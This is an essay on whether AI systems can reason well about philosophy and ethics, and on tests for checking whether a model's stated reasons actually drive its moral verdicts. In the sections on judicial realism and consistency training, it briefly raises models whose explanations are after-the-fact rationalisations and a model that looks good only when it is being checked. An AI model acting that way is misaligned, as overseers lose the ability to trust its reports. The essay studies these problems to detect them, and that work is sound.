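Two philosophers can check every step of an argument and disagree about its conclusion without either making a mistake in logic. Derek Parfit's argument about population is an example. Its first premise is that adding people whose lives are worth living does not make the world worse. Its second is that making everyone equally well off is an improvement if it raises the average. Applied repeatedly, these premises lead from a small, flourishing population to a vast one whose members have lives barely worth living, and they imply that the vast one is no worse. Of two philosophers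 who agreed with both premises at the start, one might accept this result, while the other might find it so hard to believe that she rejects the first premise.

No experiment will settle who is right in an ethical dispute. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) contrasts ethics with forecasting, where people can at least grade old or short-range predictions. Ethics never provides such feedback. Observers can record which opinions philosophers settle on, but that does not show that the opinions are true.

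### Does trust have to wait for a theory of good philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long worried that technology will advance faster than philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai (2024) compared the difficulty of getting AI to do philosophy well to that of getting image generators to draw hands, which at the time often had four or six fingers. He expected developers to fix the hands eventually, because anyone can spot a bad one, people understand how hands work, and developers can photograph more of them. Image generators did later get much better at hands. In philosophy, he argued, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit account of the method, and it is hard to tell whether a system is improving.

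A commenter objected that ordinary training on philosophical writing, with people rating the results, might be enough to make an AI good at philosophy. The commenter added that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would not give it power, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai replied that he was uncertain about many of these points, and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. He also feared that developers would make AIs persuasive, and that people would have no defence against bad philosophical arguments that sound good. Dai seems to have the stronger argument, because people find out that a mathematician is bad at maths by checking the proofs, and philosophy has no comparable check.

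As a remedy, Dai proposes research on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he reported that he was not getting far by himself and that almost nobody else was interested. The research organisation Forethought interviewed him in 2026 on topics including whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether well-designed institutions could make philosophical agreement unnecessary.

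Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people can proceed without answering the big philosophical questions, or having a procedure they are confident would answer them, as long as they take the next few steps well. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognize as bad without much philosophy. He expects advanced systems to become capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and worries more about whether they will reason that way. He calls this philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because ethics may have no correct answers.

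This is reasonable when people can notice a mistake and reverse it. But Carlsmith thinks we may not be able to put off deciding what counts as manipulation. An AI that is trying not to manipulate someone may be unable to settle this by asking her, because it can foresee that its wording will determine whether she says yes or no. A court has similar power when it chooses where to begin its account of the facts.

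The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a visiting scholar at Forethought, is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?* The blogger thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The argument is that people seem to have acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction, so developers who aim directly at philosophical skill should be able to do at least as well.

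The essay describes two plans for building AI systems that reason well about philosophy. In the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to build better systems, which then grade the next generation. This relies on people and systems being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then put the philosophical questions to whichever system does best on questions with checkable answers.

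Shulman's plan comes closest to supplying an answer key, but a way of reasoning that works in physics may not help us choose which of Parfit's premises to drop. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that finding the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The ladder has a related weakness. The best possible Kantian may reason just as well as the best possible utilitarian, in which case a grader who marks only skill would pass both. On Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

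### A model as a judge

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a language model is in much the same position as a judge. Its training data serve as precedent, the user's request is the new case, and the answer is a kind of holding. Sometimes several answers fit the precedents equally well. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on human values, then has to supply grounds for choosing among them, as theories of judging do for courts.

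Caputo pairs two legal theories with two ways of training models. The first is Dworkin's theory that a judge looks for the principles that show the law in its best light. Caputo pairs it with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, and developers train on its choices. The second is Cass Sunstein's view that judges reason mainly by analogy from particular cases, and can agree on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it. Its counterpart is a proposal from researchers at the University of Washington, who ask experts which features of a case matter, such as the user's age, have a model generate variations of the case, and collect people's judgments about how an AI should respond to each.

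The comparison with law works well for indeterminacy. Caputo points out that a principle such as doing what is "good for humanity" leaves the model to decide what that means, presumably from its training text. Cases alone do not solve this, because any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. A lawyer could, for example, bring up the size of a bicycle's wheels to distinguish one case from another. Caputo therefore suggests using cases to clarify what principles mean, and higher principles to settle conflicts between lower ones.

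But Caputo takes the legal theory from Hart, Dworkin and Sunstein rather than the realists, so the comparison is much less useful for judging whether stated reasons caused the decision. In Caputo's deliberately simplified picture, a judge studies the law, decides, and then gives her reasons, whereas Hutcheson's judge has a hunch before she finds the legal ground for it. Caputo does say that neither Dworkin nor Sunstein escapes the trap of rationalization after the fact, and hopes that AI may offer a way out because researchers can analyse models mathematically. Yet Caputo also counts models' explanations of their refusals as a benefit of Constitutional AI, because they help users understand why they were refused. A realist would first ask whether the explanation gives the actual cause of the refusal.

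### Which steadying factors could an AI philosopher have?

Developers could give a system that answers philosophical questions some of the steadying factors that Llewellyn found in appellate courts.

A model already has training in a tradition, since it has learned from more philosophy than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a law student can usually find out whether later courts followed an opinion, while a philosophy paper has no such record. Carlsmith recommends training more on good examples of people extending a concept to a new situation they actually face than on the broad theoretical arguments of academic papers. That is closer to how lawyers learn from reported cases.

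An experimenter can easily fix the record by giving every system the same description of a case and leaving out anything that should not matter, such as the user's own opinion. This is worth doing because models changed about a quarter of their moral verdicts when researchers retold the same dispute from another point of view. But an appellate court can close the record because a trial has already established the facts. Philosophers often refute a principle by inventing a case that nobody had considered, and a system confined to the record cannot do that.

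Narrowing the question helps too. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to create a person whose life is barely worth living may be asking whether this wrongs the child, whether it makes the world worse, or whether the parents should have had a happier child instead. Systems that seem to disagree may be answering different questions. But the narrower wording may itself settle the answer, as when a judicial opinion begins by calling the bicycle a vehicle.

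A developer can easily have a second AI system argue against every conclusion the first one reaches. In court, however, the opposing arguments come from different lawyers who each want to win, while two AI systems that learned from the same text may overlook the same objection.

Users can learn a model's tendencies better than any lawyer knows a court's, because they can collect thousands of its verdicts in an afternoon, but they have to start again when the company replaces the model.

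### Three judges, or one judge three times

Running many copies of a model reproduces the benefit of group decision only if the copies don't all make the same mistakes. Group decision otherwise looks like the easiest factor to reproduce, because a developer can run as many copies as it can pay for. Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right in another 44.1 per cent (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If the judges are identical copies, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time however many there are.

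One model may answer the same question differently from run to run, so taking a majority vote across runs can remove some of its random errors. Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 70 questions out of 100 right, and on the other 30 gives the wrong answer in four runs out of five. A single run gets 76 right on average, but a majority vote of three runs gets only about 73, because voting favours the model's more common answer, which is wrong on those 30 questions.

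Models from different companies can disagree, as their opposite advice on breaking contracts showed, but they learn from much of the same text, and their developers may reward similar answers. Researchers can measure how much two models' errors overlap by testing them on questions with known answers. If each model gets 30 per cent wrong and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 per cent. If both are wrong on 25 per cent, the second model adds little as a check on the first. The measured overlap is only a rough guide to philosophy, where the models may share errors of a different kind.

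Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on the questions where differently built ones converge, because systems that track the truth should end up agreeing. They should, but systems that share a mistake also agree. Agreement is better evidence if the systems differ in ways that would have led them to different answers had the question been open. Shulman's plan might provide some of this difference, since it deliberately varies how the systems reason, though they could all still take their starting intuitions from the same text. Caputo notices a similar trade-off in training, where using a single model to score answers makes the scores more consistent but may lose the range of meanings that different people would have found in a principle.

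The figure of 70 per cent also assumes that somebody has checked the judges' answers. If three independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, so consulting all three is worse than consulting one. In philosophy, nobody knows which kind of group they are consulting.

### The best case on each side

The dispute over judging suggests a way to test how much weight a system's arguments deserve. Llewellyn, with his paired canons, and Kennedy, with his two judges, both raised the worry that a skilled lawyer can make a good case for either side. An experimenter can test whether a model does the same by asking it, in separate sessions, for the best case that it is wrong to create a person whose life is barely worth living and the best case that it isn't. She makes the two essays the same length, removes any statement of the model's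 own conclusion, and gives them in random order to readers who don't know its verdict and who judge which case is stronger.

A tester should begin with questions whose answers she knows and the readers do not, such as once-disputed mathematical claims that have since been settled. The model argues both sides of each question, and the readers choose the side they find more convincing. If they choose the true side in 18 of 20 pairs, false conclusions are hard to defend to them, so the model's success in convincing them is some evidence that its conclusion is true. If they choose the true side in only 11 of 20, about what coin tosses would produce, the model can defend false conclusions to them almost as well as true ones, and its argument for a philosophical conclusion should hardly change their minds.

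Suppose the readers did well on the known questions but split evenly on the one about creating a person, so the arguments did not settle it for them. If the model still says the act is clearly wrong, it is overstating its case, like a court that says the law compelled a ruling when the precedents supported both sides. If most readers find one side's arguments stronger and the model reaches the opposite verdict, something other than those arguments may have produced its verdict. If the readers and the model agree, that is mildly encouraging, though they may just share an intuition.

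The experimenter can reduce the problem of shared intuitions by asking readers for their own views beforehand. Readers who reject a conclusion but still rate the case for it as stronger are more informative than readers who already believed it. She also needs several essays on each side, because twenty readers who prefer one essay to another may be responding to that draft. The model may write a weak case for the side it does not favour, so a philosopher or another company's model should try to strengthen it.

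Even a well-run test of this kind relies on the readers' judgment of the arguments, so it won't reveal a flaw that all the readers tend to overlook.

### Predicting verdicts from the reasons

The other test measures whether an outsider can use the system's stated reasons to predict its verdicts. The experimenter collects the system's reasons for its verdicts on a few cases and gives them to someone who has never used it, who then predicts its verdicts on 20 new cases. This person should not see a long list of past verdicts, because she might then predict well by spotting patterns in them, as Stiglitz's model did with Supreme Court votes.

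Suppose the system answers "wrong" in 60 per cent of cases of this type. Someone who knows only that can guess "wrong" every time and expect to get 12 of the 20 right, so a score of 12 is no evidence that the reasons helped an outsider. If she gets 17, they probably did help, because a guesser with a 60 per cent chance of being right on each case would get 17 or more only about once in 60 attempts. A score of 15 would be harder to interpret, because the same guesser would do at least that well about one time in eight.

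The first outsider could score above 12 even if the reasons didn't help her, because most people can guess that a model will condemn torturing a child for fun. A second outsider should therefore predict the same 20 verdicts without seeing the reasons. If he gets 16 right, most of the first outsider's 17 correct predictions came from common knowledge.

The choice of new cases matters as much as their number. Suppose the model's stated reason against creating a person whose life is barely worth living is that doing so lowers the average quality of life. The outsider should predict that the objection will disappear if everybody else is much worse off, since the new person would then raise the average. If the verdict is still that the act is wrong, the stated reason does not explain the model's verdicts. The experimenter can also include pairs of cases that differ only in something the reasons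 never mention, such as who tells the story. If the two verdicts differ, the outsider will predict one of them incorrectly, and the experimenter will have found an influence that the reasons left out.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to pass checks much like these. Developers usually score each answer separately, so they may miss a model that gives two users opposite answers to the same question. Pres and colleagues would also score answers in groups, giving 0 if they are consistent and −1 if not, and train the model to raise its average score. Some checks compare answers to related questions. For example, an answer should stay the same when only the user's stated opinion changes. Others compare what a model says about itself with what it does, for example by changing a fact the model called decisive in its chain of thought and seeing whether its answer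 changes. The prediction test involves an outsider, so it also shows whether the model's reasons are definite enough for someone else to apply.

Developers can fix a mismatch between what a model says it does and what it does by training it either to describe its behaviour more accurately or to behave as it says it does. A judge who dislikes cyclists could likewise admit this in her opinions or start deciding by the reasons she already gives. Either change would raise the outsider's score, but only the second would help cyclists.

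Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not enough. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving bland, noncommittal answers, so they would keep rewarding useful answers as well. They also accept that consistency between behaviour and explanation doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model might follow a coherent policy of looking good whenever somebody is checking. One of their examples is testing whether a model that claims to be 70 per cent confident is right 70 per cent of the time, which requires an outside source of correct answers. Philosophy lacks such a source, so researchers could check whether a model's reasons fit its verdicts, but not whether its confidence in them is justified.

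A model's verdicts can be predictable and still be wrong. Suppose the model really does judge every case by the average quality of life, and the outsider predicts all 20 verdicts correctly. In one case, everyone in the world lives in agony, and the model approves of creating another person who will suffer slightly less than the rest, because that raises the average. This verdict follows from the model's stated reason, but few people would accept it. Bentham's Bulldog lists the falsity of average utilitarianism, the theory behind the verdict, among the things that philosophers plausibly know.

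The prediction test is still useful here because it lets people find such a mistake before anyone acts on it. Once they know that the model's reasons govern its verdicts, they can work out what those reasons imply for the worst cases they can think of. They still have to decide which implications are unacceptable, and they may disagree, as Parfit's two readers did.
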